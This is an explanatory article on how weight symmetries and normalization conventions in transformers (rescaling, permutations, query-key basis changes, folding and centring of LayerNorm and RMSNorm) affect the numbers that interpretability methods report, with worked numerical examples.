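# How normalization conventions shape what interpretability methods report about neural networks

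## Why one network can have many equivalent descriptions

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable weights. These weights are set by training on data, not chosen by hand, so a finished network comes without an explanation of how it works. Interpretability research tries to supply one. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) define the mechanistic branch of this research by a practical test: an analyst understands a network's mechanisms when that knowledge helps to predict the network's behaviour or achieve another goal, such as controlling it.

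Most interpretability methods produce numbers, such as how strongly a neuron fires, how similar two internal directions are, or how much one component adds to a prediction. Analysts compute these numbers from the network's weights and its activations, which are the intermediate values between input and output. But many different sets of weights compute exactly the same function, and these numbers can differ from one set to another.

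"Normalization" has two meanings in this field. A normalization layer is a step the network carries out every time it runs. A normalization convention is a choice the analyst makes, such as rescaling a list of vectors so that each has length 1. The convention interacts with the layer but is not part of the network's computation.

### The parts of a transformer

The transformer is the design behind most large language models. It takes in text as tokens (words or fragments of words) and returns a probability for each possible next token. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes its parts in the order they operate.

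An embedding table turns each token into a vector of d numbers, where d ranges from hundreds in small models to tens of thousands in large ones. This vector is the start of the residual stream, the vector at each token position that every layer reads from and adds to. This description draws heavily on *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021), which treats the stream as a communication channel. The stream does no processing of its own, so at any depth it is the token's embedding plus the outputs of all earlier layers.

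Attention heads move information between positions. Write x_i for the residual vector at position i. A head multiplies x_i by a matrix W_Q to get a "query", and multiplies the vector at each position j up to i by a matrix W_K to get a "key". It takes the dot product of the query with each key, divides by the square root of the head's own width (often 64 or 128), and converts the results into positive weights a_ij that add up to 1. The head then adds this vector to the stream at position i:

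Σ_j a_ij · x_j W_V W_O

An attention head has four learned matrices, W_Q, W_K, W_V and W_O. Without bias terms, they affect the head's output only through two products, W_Q W_K^T and W_V W_O, so different matrices with the same products give the same head.

An MLP layer works on each position separately. It multiplies the residual vector by an input matrix, applies a nonlinear function to each resulting number, and multiplies by an output matrix before adding the result to the stream. A neuron is one of the values that come out of the nonlinear function. Its input weights determine when it fires, and its output weights determine what it then adds to the stream. The simplest nonlinear function in common use is ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero.

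In modern models a normalization layer precedes each attention and MLP layer. The older kind is LayerNorm, which acts on entry i of a vector x as follows:

LayerNorm(x)_i = g_i · (x_i − μ) / σ + b_i

Here μ is the mean of the d entries and σ is their standard deviation, √(Σ_i (x_i − μ)² / d). The learned factor g_i is the gain, and b_i is a learned bias. Zhang and Sennrich (2019), in *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization*, proposed a cheaper alternative that leaves the mean alone:

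RMSNorm(x)_i = g_i · x_i / RMS(x), where RMS(x) = √(Σ_i x_i² / d)

*Root Mean Square Layer Normalization* (2019) reported that RMSNorm performed comparably to LayerNorm with running times 7 to 64 per cent shorter, and later models such as Llama 2 adopted it. Unlike LayerNorm, RMSNorm does not subtract the mean, and as used in transformers it also has no bias. *Stability of Transformers under Layer Normalization* (2025) lists both differences.

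LayerNorm and RMSNorm give different results for the vector (1, 1, 7, 7) when every gain is 1 and every bias is 0. The vector's mean is 4 and its standard deviation is 3, so LayerNorm returns (−1, −1, 1, 1). Its root-mean-square size is 5, so RMSNorm returns (0.2, 0.2, 1.4, 1.4). Doubling the vector changes neither result. Adding 10 to every entry doesn't change the LayerNorm output, but it changes the RMSNorm output to roughly (0.77, 0.77, 1.19, 1.19). When a vector's mean is zero, both methods divide by the same number.

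After the last layer and a final normalization, the unembedding matrix turns the residual vector into one score, or logit, for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function then converts the logits z into probabilities, giving token t the probability p_t = e^(z_t) / Σ_s e^(z_s).

Analysts use several tools to study or change a network's activations. A linear probe is a simple classifier, often a logistic regression, trained to detect a labelled concept in the activations. A steering vector is a direction added to the activations while the model runs, to push its output towards some behaviour. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a separate small model that learns to rewrite activations as a sum of a few vectors from a large dictionary. Its encoder computes the strength of each feature, and its decoder holds the vectors. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025)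 contrasts probes, which are trained to detect one specified concept, with dictionary methods, which are meant to decompose the activations completely.

### One neuron, several sets of weights

Consider a ReLU neuron with one input and one output. The input is 2 and the input weight is 3, so the neuron receives 6. ReLU leaves 6 unchanged, so the activation is also 6. The output weight is 5, so the output is 30.

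If we change the input weight to 30 and the output weight to 0.5, the same input produces an activation of 60, and the output is still 30. With an input of 4, the activations are 12 in the first version and 120 in the second, and the output is 60 in both. With an input of −2, both versions give zero. No experiment on inputs and outputs could distinguish the two versions, but an analyst who measures how strongly the neuron fires will report a number ten times larger for the second.

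The cancellation works because ReLU(cz) = c · ReLU(z) for any positive c. If a neuron's input weights and any bias are multiplied by c and its output weights are divided by c, the two changes undo each other. *Functional Similarity Metric for Neural Networks* (2026) gives the general version for a whole layer, in which each neuron has its own factor and the next layer still receives exactly the same input. A layer of 3,072 ReLU neurons therefore has 3,072 independent scales.

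The factor must be positive, because ReLU leaves 6 unchanged but turns −6 into 0. Rescaling also doesn't work with every nonlinear function. *Same Function, Different Trajectory* (2026) excludes GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU, because it lacks the scaling property. A GELU neuron outputs 0.84 for an input of 1 and almost exactly 10 for an input of 10, but exact scaling would give 8.4. An analyst therefore has to check whether a given model's architecture allows rescaling.

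The neuron is a minimal example of a gauge freedom, which is a set of changes to a network's internal weights and activations that leave its outputs exactly the same. Zhao, Walters and Yu (2025) give the formal condition in *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces*: f(g·θ, x) = f(θ, x) for every θ and x, where f is the network's output, θ the weights, x the input and g the change. Their survey also covers looser notions, such as changes that preserve only the training loss or only the outputs on certain data, but these are not gauge freedoms in the strict sense. For example, pruning a network without losing test accuracy produces a different function that scores equally well.

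On a real computer, equivalent descriptions of a network give the same outputs up to rounding error. Cain (2026), in *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces*, rewrote the hidden layer of a small classifier of handwritten digits and adjusted the next layer to compensate. The logits moved by at most about 0.000015, and every prediction stayed the same. Large models can be rewritten in many such ways. Van Nierop (2024), in *Transformer models are gauge invariant*, counted about 1.47 million redundant dimensions in GPT-2, equal to 1.3 per cent of its parameter count, but did not claim to have found them all.

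A convention, or canonical form, is a rule that picks one version out of all the equivalent ones. Several reasonable rules exist even for one neuron:

| Version | Input weight | Output weight | Activation at input 2 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3 | 5 | 6 | 30 |
| Rescaled tenfold | 30 | 0.5 | 60 | 30 |
| Rule: input weight is 1 | 1 | 15 | 2 | 30 |
| Rule: output weight is 1 | 15 | 1 | 30 | 30 |
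| Rule: both weights are equal | 3.87 | 3.87 | 7.75 | 30 |

These rules are neither true nor false, but some are more useful than others. Setting the output weight to 1 is convenient because the activation then equals the neuron's contribution. Making the weights equal minimizes the sum of their squares, giving 30, compared with 34 for the original pair and about 900 for the rescaled one. Theiss, Saxe and colleagues (2026) studied small-weight rules like this one in networks with one hidden layer, in *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks*. Under the conditions they establish, such a rule leaves a single internal geometry, in which each feature has a weight that reflects its contribution to the function. This is a good reason to adopt the rule, but it doesn't show that a given trained network already follows it.

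An invariant is a quantity that has the same value in every equivalent version of the network. In the table, the output and the product of the two weights, which is always 15, are invariants. Whether the neuron is on for a given input is also invariant, and so is the ratio between its activations on two inputs, since 12 to 6 is the same ratio as 120 to 60.

The activation is covariant, which means that it changes by a known rule when the network is rewritten, so it can be translated between versions. Interventions need the same translation. Adding 1 to the activation raises the output by 5 in the original version but by 0.5 in the rescaled one, where an analyst has to add 10 to reproduce the original effect.

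Armenta (2026) argues in *Hidden Activations are not Enough I* that hidden activations depend on a network's parameterization as well as its function. They can still be useful. Armenta compared ordinary activations with an invariant alternative for detecting adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to fool a classifier. On AlexNet, an image classifier, the ordinary activations performed better with five of six detectors and against all 16 attacks. A detector trained and run on the same fixed weights doesn't need to convert between parameterizations.

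Altitudes depend on the choice of zero, but differences in altitude do not. Swiss surveyors measure heights from the Pierres du Niton, a pair of rocks in the harbour of Geneva. A measurement of 1845 put the reference point at 376.86 metres above the sea, and the modern value is 373.6. Adopting the new figure lowered the official height of every summit that relied on the old one by 3.26 metres, but the climb from valley to peak stayed the same. Rescaling a neuron multiplies its values by a constant, which preserves their ratios but not their differences. Logits are closer to altitudes, since adding one constant to all of them cancels in the softmax.

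The term "gauge" for this kind of redundancy comes from physics. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gauge Theories in Physics* describes a continuing dispute over whether quantities such as the electrostatic potential are part of a theory's content at all. The metaphysics is easier for networks, because the activation of 60 is a number in a computer's memory that anyone can look up. It is still unclear what an analyst can conclude from that number about the function the network computes.

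When engineers prepare a model for compression, they may change its weights without changing the function it computes. *Same Function, Different Gradients* (Kim, 2026) cites methods that even out the weight ranges of neighbouring layers, move scale from activations into weights, or rotate the internal representation before deleting rows and columns. An analyst who downloads the result therefore inherits a version that somebody chose for storage or speed. Kim also examined eight public models that nobody had deliberately rescaled and found paired attention matrices of unequal magnitude. The imbalance was mild enough to remove with factors between 0.837 and 1.077, so a tenfold change is an illustration, not a typical case. Even so, the mildest rescalings in Kim's tests changed the ranking of attention heads by gradient size, which measures how sensitive the loss is to each head's weights.

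### Convention, cause and agreement between networks

Three questions about a number are easy to confuse: whether it depends on convention, whether the thing it measures has any causal effect on the output, and whether a separately trained network would show the same thing. Each question needs a different kind of evidence.

An analyst can use algebra to test whether a number depends on convention, by rewriting the network in an equivalent form and recomputing the number. Testing whether a neuron is causally relevant requires an intervention. *Math for AI safety* (2026) gives activation patching as the standard example, which replaces part of an activation with the value it takes on a different input and measures whether the behaviour changes. In the one-neuron network, patching the activation from input 4 into a run on input 2 raises the output from 30 to 60 in both versions, because the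 patched value is 12 in the original and 120 in the rescaled one. The neuron therefore affects the output, even though the size of its activation depends on convention. Overwriting the activation with a fixed value of 12, by contrast, gives 60 in the original version and 6 in the rescaled one.

A measurement can also be invariant when it describes something the network does not use. Suppose a second neuron also responds to the input but has an output weight of zero, so nothing downstream uses it. A probe trained on that neuron could recover any positive input perfectly, and retraining the probe after a rescaling would give the same accuracy. Sharkey and colleagues list this among the field's open problems: probes detect correlations in hidden activations, which need not be causal variables.

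Whether separately trained networks work the same way is an empirical question about training. Two runs that start from different random weights usually produce different functions, in which case no gauge change can turn one network into the other. *Math for AI safety* describes networks that learn to multiply elements of a mathematical group. They do this using irreducible representations, the elementary ways of writing the group as matrices, but which ones they use varies with the random seed. A finding that one network relies on a particular representation could therefore hold in every equivalent version of that network, and be confirmed by every intervention on it, but still be false of a network trained from another seed.

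Comparing the internal geometry of two networks does not by itself show whether they compute the same function. Theiss and colleagues trained two-neuron ReLU networks on XOR, which requires detecting when exactly one of two inputs is on. Training produced six distinct solutions, in two families that solved the task with different functions. The researchers then compared networks by how similarly each one represents pairs of inputs. These similarity patterns could be almost uncorrelated between wider networks that computed exactly the same function, and highly correlated between networks that computed different functions.

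A measurement can depend on convention without being arbitrary in practice. In *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) rotated the residual stream of a trained transformer and changed all its weights to match. The loss barely changed, so the original axes were not essential to the model's performance. Yet ordinary training had put unusually large values on a few of those axes, and they thought the most likely cause was the optimizer, the procedure that updates the weights. The position of those values depends on the coordinates, but it still carries information about how the network was trained.

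## Listing the changes that leave a transformer's outputs unchanged

To tell whether an internal number depends on convention, an analyst needs a list of the changes that leave the network's outputs unchanged. For a transformer the list is fairly short, because most of the changes come from one piece of algebra. If a network multiplies by a matrix A and then by a matrix B, replacing A with AS and B with S⁻¹B, for any invertible matrix S, doesn't change the result, since S and S⁻¹ cancel. In a real network, a step such as a nonlinear function, a rotation that encodes position, or a normalization layer usually comes between the two multiplications. Applying S before that step must then give the same result as applying it after, which rules out most matrices.

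The formulas below treat vectors as rows, as before, so weights multiply from the right.

### MLP neurons

An MLP layer computes φ(x W_in + b) W_out, where φ is the nonlinear function. To swap neurons 5 and 9, an analyst swaps columns 5 and 9 of W_in, entries 5 and 9 of b, and rows 5 and 9 of W_out. A general reordering uses a permutation matrix P, replacing W_in with W_in P, b with bP, and W_out with P^T W_out. Because φ applies the same function to every entry, φ(zP) = φ(z)P, and because P P^T is the identity, the layer's output doesn't change. Neuron indices are therefore arbitrary labels, and a layer of 3,072 neurons has 3,072! equivalent orderings.

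Reordering hidden units is the oldest entry on the list. *Signed-Permutation Coordinate Transport for RMSNorm Transformers* (Sweeney, 2026) credits Robert Hecht-Nielsen with describing these permutations in 1990. Two years later, Héctor Sussmann proved that reordering units and flipping their signs are the only changes that preserve the function of a network with one hidden layer of tanh units, none of them superfluous. Flipping signs works there because tanh(−z) = −tanh(z), so negating a unit's input weights negates its output, and negating its output weights cancels the change. The activation functions in modern transformers lack this property. GELU, for example, maps 1 to 0.84 but −1 to −0.16.

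The positive rescaling from the previous section leaves the network's outputs unchanged for ReLU neurons but not for GELU neurons. GELU is defined as GELU(z) = z · Φ(z), where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. Multiplying the input by c gives cz · Φ(cz), but exact scaling would need cz · Φ(z). SiLU, which replaces Φ with the logistic function, doesn't scale exactly either, for the same reason.

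Mixing neurons together without changing the outputs is even harder. *GaugeQuant* (2026), which searches for rotations that make models easier to store at low precision, considers rotating the hidden activations just before W_out. W_out can undo the rotation, but the weights cannot fully absorb it, because merging it into W_in would require moving it before φ.

Llama, Qwen and many other recent models use a gated MLP, which has two input matrices:

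(φ(x W_gate) ⊙ (x W_up)) W_down

The symbol ⊙ means entry-by-entry multiplication. The W_up branch contains no nonlinear function, so multiplying column j of W_up by any nonzero number c and dividing row j of W_down by c leaves the output unchanged. Suppose φ is SiLU, the gate receives 2 and the W_up branch gives 3. The gate's value is then 1.76 and the neuron's activation is 5.28, which an output weight of 0.5 scales to 2.64. With c = −10, the W_up branch gives −30, the activation is −52.8 and the output weight is −0.05, so the output is still 2.64.

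Gating therefore restores the rescaling that GELU and SiLU otherwise prevent, and also allows negative factors. This makes the sign of a gated neuron's activation a matter of convention, unlike whether a ReLU neuron is on, which is invariant. The gate's value stays at 1.76 as long as the analyst doesn't change W_gate.

### Attention heads

An attention head's score for two positions is q k^T, where the query q and the key k have width d_h. For any invertible d_h by d_h matrix S, replacing W_Q with W_Q S and W_K with W_K (S⁻¹)^T leaves the score unchanged, because q S S⁻¹ k^T = q k^T. Morrow (2026), in *Multi-Head Self Attention is a Parameter Identification Mechanism*, gives this derivation and counts d_h² free parameters per head, or 4,096 for a head of width 64.

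The query (1, 2) and the key (3, 1) have a dot product of 5. Multiplying the query's first coordinate by 10 and dividing the key's by 10 gives (10, 2) and (0.3, 1). Their dot product is still 5, but the angle between them has grown from 45 to 62 degrees. Yao, Li and Liu (2026) conclude more generally, in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, that lengths and angles among queries or keys are not properties of the model's function. This change does not affect the residual stream, so it gives no reason to doubt angles measured there. An analyst has to check whether each measurement could be altered, at the point where it was taken, by changes that preserve the model's outputs.

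If a model has query and key biases, they must change along with the weights, with b_Q becoming b_Q S and b_K becoming b_K (S⁻¹)^T. Morrow shows that leaving the biases unchanged alters the attention scores. The key bias can also change on its own without affecting the outputs, because it adds the same amount, q b_K^T, to a query's score with every key, and the softmax cancels any constant added to all the scores. Accordingly, in Morrow's training runs the gradient of the key bias was zero to numerical precision, while the gradient of the query bias was small but not zero.

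The value-output pair can be changed in the same way as the query-key pair, by replacing W_V with W_V S and W_O with S⁻¹ W_O. The head only takes a weighted sum over positions between the two multiplications, and this sum is linear, so S and S⁻¹ cancel. A value bias b_V adds the same vector, b_V W_O, to the output whatever the head attends to, because the attention weights add up to 1. An output bias also adds a constant vector, so only the sum of the two vectors affects the output.

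Whole heads can also trade places, since a layer adds up their outputs and a sum doesn't depend on order. *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers* (2026) lists this reordering alongside the changes inside each head.

#### How rotary position encoding narrows the query-key freedom

Many recent models encode position by rotating queries and keys (RoPE). This method groups the d_h coordinates into d_h/2 planes and rotates each plane by an angle proportional to the token's position, at a different rate for each plane. The query and key rotations combine into a single rotation R_τ that depends on the distance τ between the tokens, so the attention score is q R_τ k^T.

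Suppose we multiply the query weights by a matrix S and the key weights by a matrix T. The score stays the same for every query and key only if S R_τ T^T = R_τ at every distance. Yao and colleagues solve this in two steps. At distance zero, R_τ is the identity, so T^T must be S⁻¹, as before. At other distances, the condition becomes S R_τ = R_τ S, so S must commute with all the rotations. Within each plane, S can therefore only rotate and scale uniformly. It can't mix planes, because they turn at different speeds.

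This leaves two free numbers per plane, an angle and a scale, so each head has d_h free dimensions instead of d_h². For a head of width 128, that is 128 instead of 16,384. *Functional Equivalence in Attention* (2026) proves that attention with RoPE allows no other changes except reordering heads and the value-output freedom, which RoPE does not reduce. The remaining freedom can still change the angles between keys, since each plane has its own scale. RoPE removes the freedom in the key bias, because the rotation makes the added term depend on the distance between tokens.

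Other design choices narrow the list further:

- In grouped-query attention, several query heads share one key head and one value head. The shared head can change only once, so all the query heads in its group must change to match. Morrow works out the case of Llama-2-70B, which has 64 query heads in 8 groups. Sharing reduces the query-key freedom from 1,048,576 dimensions per layer to 131,072, and RoPE reduces it again to 1,024.
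- Some models normalize queries and keys before rotating them. According to *WUSH-KV* (2026), generic gains in those normalization layers, together with RoPE, leave only a choice of sign for each plane. More changes become possible if the analyst may alter the gains too.

A single scale factor per head is still permitted with RoPE and grouping, as Kim and *Same Function, Different Trajectory* both note, although grouped heads have to share it. An analyst can therefore run a simple rescaling test on a Llama-style model without working out the full set of permitted matrices.

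Training can move a model along these free directions. Morrow trained a small GPT on Shakespeare's text for 5,000 steps and tracked W_Q^T W_Q − W_K^T W_K, which measures the imbalance between a head's query and key weights. In theory, exact gradient descent with very small steps never changes this difference. Plain stochastic gradient descent kept it nearly constant, but AdamW, the usual optimizer for language models, did not. Morrow then rebalanced the two matrices every 200 steps, and the loss was no worse. The imbalance in a trained head can therefore come from the optimizer and have no effect on what the head computes.

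### The residual stream

Changes inside a head or an MLP layer cancel before they reach the residual stream, but the stream itself can also be changed by multiplying every residual vector x by an invertible matrix G. Each matrix W that writes to the stream, including the embedding table, becomes WG, and the output biases are also multiplied by G. Each matrix W that reads from the stream, including the unembedding, becomes G⁻¹W. A read then gives xGG⁻¹W = xW, so queries, keys, values and neuron activations stay the same.

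All layers have to use the same G because the skip connection adds each layer's input x to its output f(x), giving x + f(x). Suppose an analyst wants to apply G before a layer and a different matrix H after it. The layer's output weights can be changed to produce f(x)H, but the skip connection has no weights to change, so it still carries xG. The sum is then xG + f(x)H instead of the required xH + f(x)H, and the two are equal for every x only if G = H.

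Van Nierop derived this constraint in 2024, along with the contrasting result that the head changes in each layer are independent of those in other layers. Adding a learnable matrix to every skip connection would give each layer its own G without changing the net number of parameters, because the matrices would add as many redundant dimensions as weights.

#### What the normalization layers permit

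Without normalization layers, any invertible change of basis G would leave the outputs unchanged. With them, normalizing xG must give the same result as normalizing x and then multiplying by G. An analyst can also rescale the gains without changing the outputs, by multiplying one coordinate's gain and bias by c and dividing the matching row of every matrix that reads from that normalization layer by c. Folding uses this rescaling to set all the gains to 1. The permitted choices of G depend on whether the analyst has folded the gains or kept them explicit.

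RMSNorm divides a vector by its root-mean-square size, which any rotation or reflection G preserves. The explicit gains restrict G further. Let diag(g) be the matrix with the gains on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The rewritten normalization layer needs G^T diag(g) G in its place, but it can store only one number per coordinate, so this matrix must also be diagonal. For example, rotating two coordinates with gains 1 and 3 by 45 degrees gives a matrix with 2 in both diagonal positions and −1 in the other two, which the layer cannot represent. If the gains all differ, the matrix is diagonal only when G is a signed permutation, meaning that it sends each axis to an axis, possibly with a change of sign.

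LayerNorm also subtracts the mean, so the signs of individual coordinates can't be flipped independently. In the previous section's example, LayerNorm turned (1, 1, 7, 7) into (−1, −1, 1, 1). For independent flips to work, flipping the sign of the first input would have to flip only the first output, giving (1, −1, 1, 1). Instead, the mean falls from 4 to 3.5, and LayerNorm returns roughly (−1.26, −0.70, 0.98, 0.98). With RMSNorm, only the first output flips, and (0.2, 0.2, 1.4, 1.4) becomes (−0.2, 0.2, 1.4, 1.4). Flipping every sign at once works with LayerNorm because the mean flips too, provided the analyst also flips the sign of the layer's bias.

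Sweeney combined these observations in a theorem about transformers with explicit gains. With RMSNorm, the permitted changes to the residual stream include all 2^d · d! signed permutations. With LayerNorm, they are the ordinary permutations, up to one global sign. In both cases, each gain moves with its coordinate but keeps its sign, because the activation itself already changes sign where needed.

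For RMSNorm, the theorem also rules out any other rotation or reflection, as long as every pair of coordinates has different gains in at least one normalization layer. Sweeney checked the stored gains of five public models from the Llama 3.2, SmolLM2 and TinyLlama families. Single layers had ties involving up to 345 coordinates, but no two coordinates had the same gain in every layer.

The theorem covers only changes that preserve length and pass through the normalization layers, but other changes to the weights can also leave the outputs unchanged. Scaling everything that writes to the stream by a positive factor c is one example, because both kinds of normalization divide c out. In practice the cancellation is very slightly inexact, because implementations add a small constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero.

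After folding, every gain is equal, so the gains no longer distinguish one axis from another, and RMSNorm only divides the vector by a number that no rotation can change. *Privacy from Symmetry* (2026) proves that for any orthogonal matrix G, xG has the same length as x, so normalizing xG gives the normalized x times G. Every rotation and reflection is therefore permitted, and for d = 4,096 these form a space of 8,386,560 dimensions.

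Folded LayerNorm still subtracts the mean. This removes the part of a vector that lies along (1, 1, …, 1), so G must leave that line in place. A rotation that tilted the line would make LayerNorm remove the wrong part of the vector. In three dimensions, for example, a half turn about the line sends (1, 0, 0) to (−1/3, 2/3, 2/3). All three coordinates change, but the mean stays 1/3. Van Nierop calculates that the permitted rotations form a space of (d − 1)(d − 2)/2 dimensions, since they have one fewer direction to act on than under RMSNorm.

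### Numerical checks and dimension counts

Sweeney tested the theorem by applying random relabellings to seven models and comparing logits before and after. Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B, Llama-2-7B-chat, TinyLlama-1.1B and T5-small received signed permutations. BERT-base and the image classifier ViT-B/16, which use LayerNorm, received ordinary permutations. The largest change in any logit was 0.000128, about what rounding in 32-bit arithmetic would produce.

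Two controls did not preserve the logits. Independent sign flips on GPT-2, a LayerNorm model, moved them by as much as 105.8. Sweeney also added output biases to TinyLlama, which normally has none, and relabelled the residual stream without relabelling the biases, which moved the logits by 10.1. The same relabelling preserved the logits once it was applied to the biases too, so the error came from leaving out that one parameter. The tests used only five short prompts per language model, but that is enough to expose errors of this size. The claim that no other rotations preserve the outputs depends on the proof.

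Wang and Wang (2026), in *Complete Characterization of Gauge Symmetries in Transformer Architectures*, prove that the query-key changes, the value-output changes and the reordering of heads are the only weight changes that leave a standard attention layer's outputs unchanged. The proof assumes full-rank weight matrices and a technical condition they call head-wise attention controllability. They count over 1.1 million redundant dimensions in a transformer with 110 million parameters. In GPT-2 models with 124 million to 1.5 billion parameters, valid changes preserved the outputs to machine precision and invalid ones produced large errors.

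Wang and Wang describe the changes that leave the whole model's outputs unchanged as a product, with an independent factor for each layer. These factors cover changes inside the layers, which leave the residual stream as it is. The product doesn't include the rotation of the residual stream, because all layers must share that rotation and it can't be set independently for each one.

Van Nierop's count for GPT-2 has one term for the attention heads and one for the shared rotation. Twelve layers of twelve heads, each of width 64, give 2 × 12 × 12 × 64² = 1,179,648 dimensions, in line with Wang and Wang's figure. The shared rotation adds 293,761, which brings the total to the 1.47 million mentioned earlier. The rotation term assumes that the gains have been folded into the weights. If the analyst keeps GPT-2's gains explicit and fixed, the residual stream allows only reorderings and a global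 sign flip, which are discrete changes and add no dimensions.

The same formula overstates how many dimensions of weight change leave a newer model's outputs unchanged. Van Nierop applied it to the 65-billion-parameter LLaMA and got 201 million, of which about 84 million come from unrestricted query-key changes. But LLaMA uses RoPE, which restricts those changes to about 0.66 million dimensions and lowers the total to roughly 118 million.

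### The inventory

| Part | Change that preserves the outputs | What breaks or narrows it |
|---|---|---|
| MLP neurons | Any reordering | Different nonlinear functions for different neurons |
| ReLU neuron | Input weights and bias times c, output weights divided by c, for positive c | GELU or SiLU; a negative c |
| Gated neuron | W_up column times c, W_down row divided by c, for any nonzero c | Applying c to the gate as well |
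| Query-key pair | Any invertible matrix on the queries, its inverse transpose on the keys | RoPE leaves one rotation and one scale per plane; grouping forces heads to share a change; biases must change too |
| Key bias | Any shift | RoPE |
| Value-output pair | Any invertible matrix on W_V, its inverse on W_O | Grouping forces heads to share a change |
| Heads in a layer | Any reordering | Grouping: query heads must stay with their shared key and value head |
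| Gain of a normalization layer | Gain and bias times c, matching rows of the reading weights divided by c | For the final layer, using one matrix as both embedding and unembedding |
| Size of the residual stream | Everything that writes to it times a positive c | The small constant in the denominator; a shared embedding and unembedding, unless the final gain compensates |
| Residual stream, RMSNorm with explicit gains | One signed permutation for all layers | Rotations that mix coordinates with different gains |
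| Residual stream, LayerNorm with explicit gains | One permutation for all layers, with an optional global sign | Independent sign flips |
| Residual stream, folded RMSNorm | One rotation or reflection for all layers | Restoring unequal gains; a different rotation in each layer |
| Residual stream, folded LayerNorm | One rotation or reflection that keeps the all-ones line in place | Tilting the all-ones line |

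## Choosing how to load the weights: folding and centring

An analyst usually makes the first choice of convention when loading a model, often without noticing. Most public models come from Hugging Face, a site that hosts weights and the code to run them. Analysis software may rewrite those weights into an equivalent form when it loads them. TransformerLens, an open-source library that Neel Nanda created for mechanistic interpretability, can load more than 9,000 language models and record or edit their activations.

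TransformerLens' *transformer_lens.weight_processing module* describes five rewriting steps. The software can fold each normalization layer into the weights that read from it, centre the weights that write to the residual stream, centre the unembedding, move value biases into the output bias, and refactor the matrices inside each attention head. Centring the unembedding shifts all the logits at a position by the same amount, which the softmax cancels. The other steps change the model's internals but, where the architecture permits them, leave the logits unchanged.

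### Folding the gain and bias

Write n(x) for the output of a normalization layer before it applies the gain g and bias b. If a matrix W with bias c reads from the layer, it computes:

(n(x) diag(g) + b) W + c = n(x) (diag(g) W) + (bW + c)

Only n(x) depends on the input, so the software can store diag(g) W (W with each row i multiplied by g_i) as the new weights and bW + c as the new bias, then set the layer's gain to 1 and its bias to 0. Every matrix that reads from the layer must be changed in the same way, so in an attention layer the queries, keys and values each absorb the gain and bias. GPT-Neo has no query, key or value biases, so TransformerLens creates them to hold the extra term. The software must compute the new bias from the old W, because multiplying b by the folded weights would apply the gain to b as well.

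Take a residual stream with two coordinates, an RMSNorm layer with gain (2, 1), and a neuron with input weights (1, 1). The residual vector (7, 1) has a root-mean-square size of 5, so n(x) is (1.4, 0.2). The gain turns this into (2.8, 0.2), and the neuron receives 3. After folding, the neuron's input weights are (2, 1) and act directly on (1.4, 0.2). The neuron still receives 3, but the cosine between its input weights and the first axis has risen from 0.71 to 0.89.

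The folded weights better show what the neuron reads from the stream. If another component writes (1, −1), the dot product of that write with the raw weights is 0, which suggests the write doesn't affect the neuron. But its dot product with the folded weights is 1, so it raises the neuron's input by 1/5 as long as the divisor stays at 5. The raw weights apply to a vector that the gain has already scaled, so an analyst can't compare them directly with what other components write.

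In LayerNorm models, TransformerLens also subtracts the mean from each folded reading weight. This doesn't change the model's output, because the entries of n(x) sum to zero and so adding a constant to every entry of a reading weight has no effect. For example, (2, 1, 0) becomes (1, 0, −1), and its cosine with the first axis falls from 0.89 back to 0.71. The subtraction has to come after the folding, because the entries of n(x) generally stop sum­ming to zero once they are multiplied by the gain. With RMSNorm they don't sum to zero even before the gain is applied, and the library's documentation says to switch this step off.

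Folding also requires a normalization layer directly in front of the reading weights. OLMo 2 normalizes what each layer writes, so its layers read the stream unnormalized. TransformerLens' *Coverage for transformer_lens/HookedTransformer.py* shows that the old loader does not fold or centre OLMo 2. The loader also skips folding for mixture-of-experts models, which send each token to a few of many MLPs.

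### Centring what the layers write

LayerNorm starts by subtracting the mean of the residual vector, so the mean never reaches any layer that reads from the stream. Let C be the matrix I − J/d, where J is a d by d matrix of ones. Multiplying a vector by C subtracts its mean from every entry. The residual vector is a sum of the embeddings and the outputs h_1, h_2 and so on of earlier layers, and C acts on each term separately:

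(e + h_1 + h_2 + …) C = eC + h_1 C + h_2 C + …

Each output has the form zW + c, so the software centres it by replacing W with WC and c with cC. It does this for the token and position embeddings and for the output weights and biases of every attention and MLP layer. The stream then holds xC instead of x. These two vectors differ only in their mean, so LayerNorm returns the same result for both, and every later layer receives the same input as before.

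The residual vector (4, 2, 0) has mean 2, so centring turns it into (2, 0, −2). Its length falls from 4.47 to 2.83. LayerNorm with a gain of 1 and no bias divides by a standard deviation of 1.63 for both vectors and returns (1.22, 0, −1.22).

RMSNorm doesn't subtract the mean, so the same change alters its output. It turns (4, 2, 0) into (1.55, 0.77, 0), but turns the centred vector (2, 0, −2) into (1.22, 0, −1.22). Centring removes the mean, which the network was using, and also makes the divisor smaller. Centring would leave the output unchanged only if the stream already had mean zero at every position.

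LayerNorm and RMSNorm give the same output when the input's mean is zero. In *Enjoy Your Layer Normalization with the Computational Efficiency of RMSNorm*, Guo, Yue and colleagues (2026) therefore centre the weights upstream of a LayerNorm and replace it with RMSNorm, which needs less computation. Whole models run 2 to 12 per cent faster and make the same predictions. To check that the replacement is valid, they trace each LayerNorm's input back through the network. Every branch of a residual sum has to be centred. The replacement generally doesn't work if there is a ReLU or softmax between the last linear layer and the LayerNorm, or if branches are concatenated instead of added.

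An analyst who keeps LayerNorm in place is less likely to notice a mistake. For example, if the software fails to centre the embeddings, the outputs stay correct because LayerNorm removes any remaining mean. The lengths of the residual vectors will be wrong for the stated convention, but comparing logits will not reveal this. The analyst can check directly by computing the means of a few residual vectors, which should each be zero.

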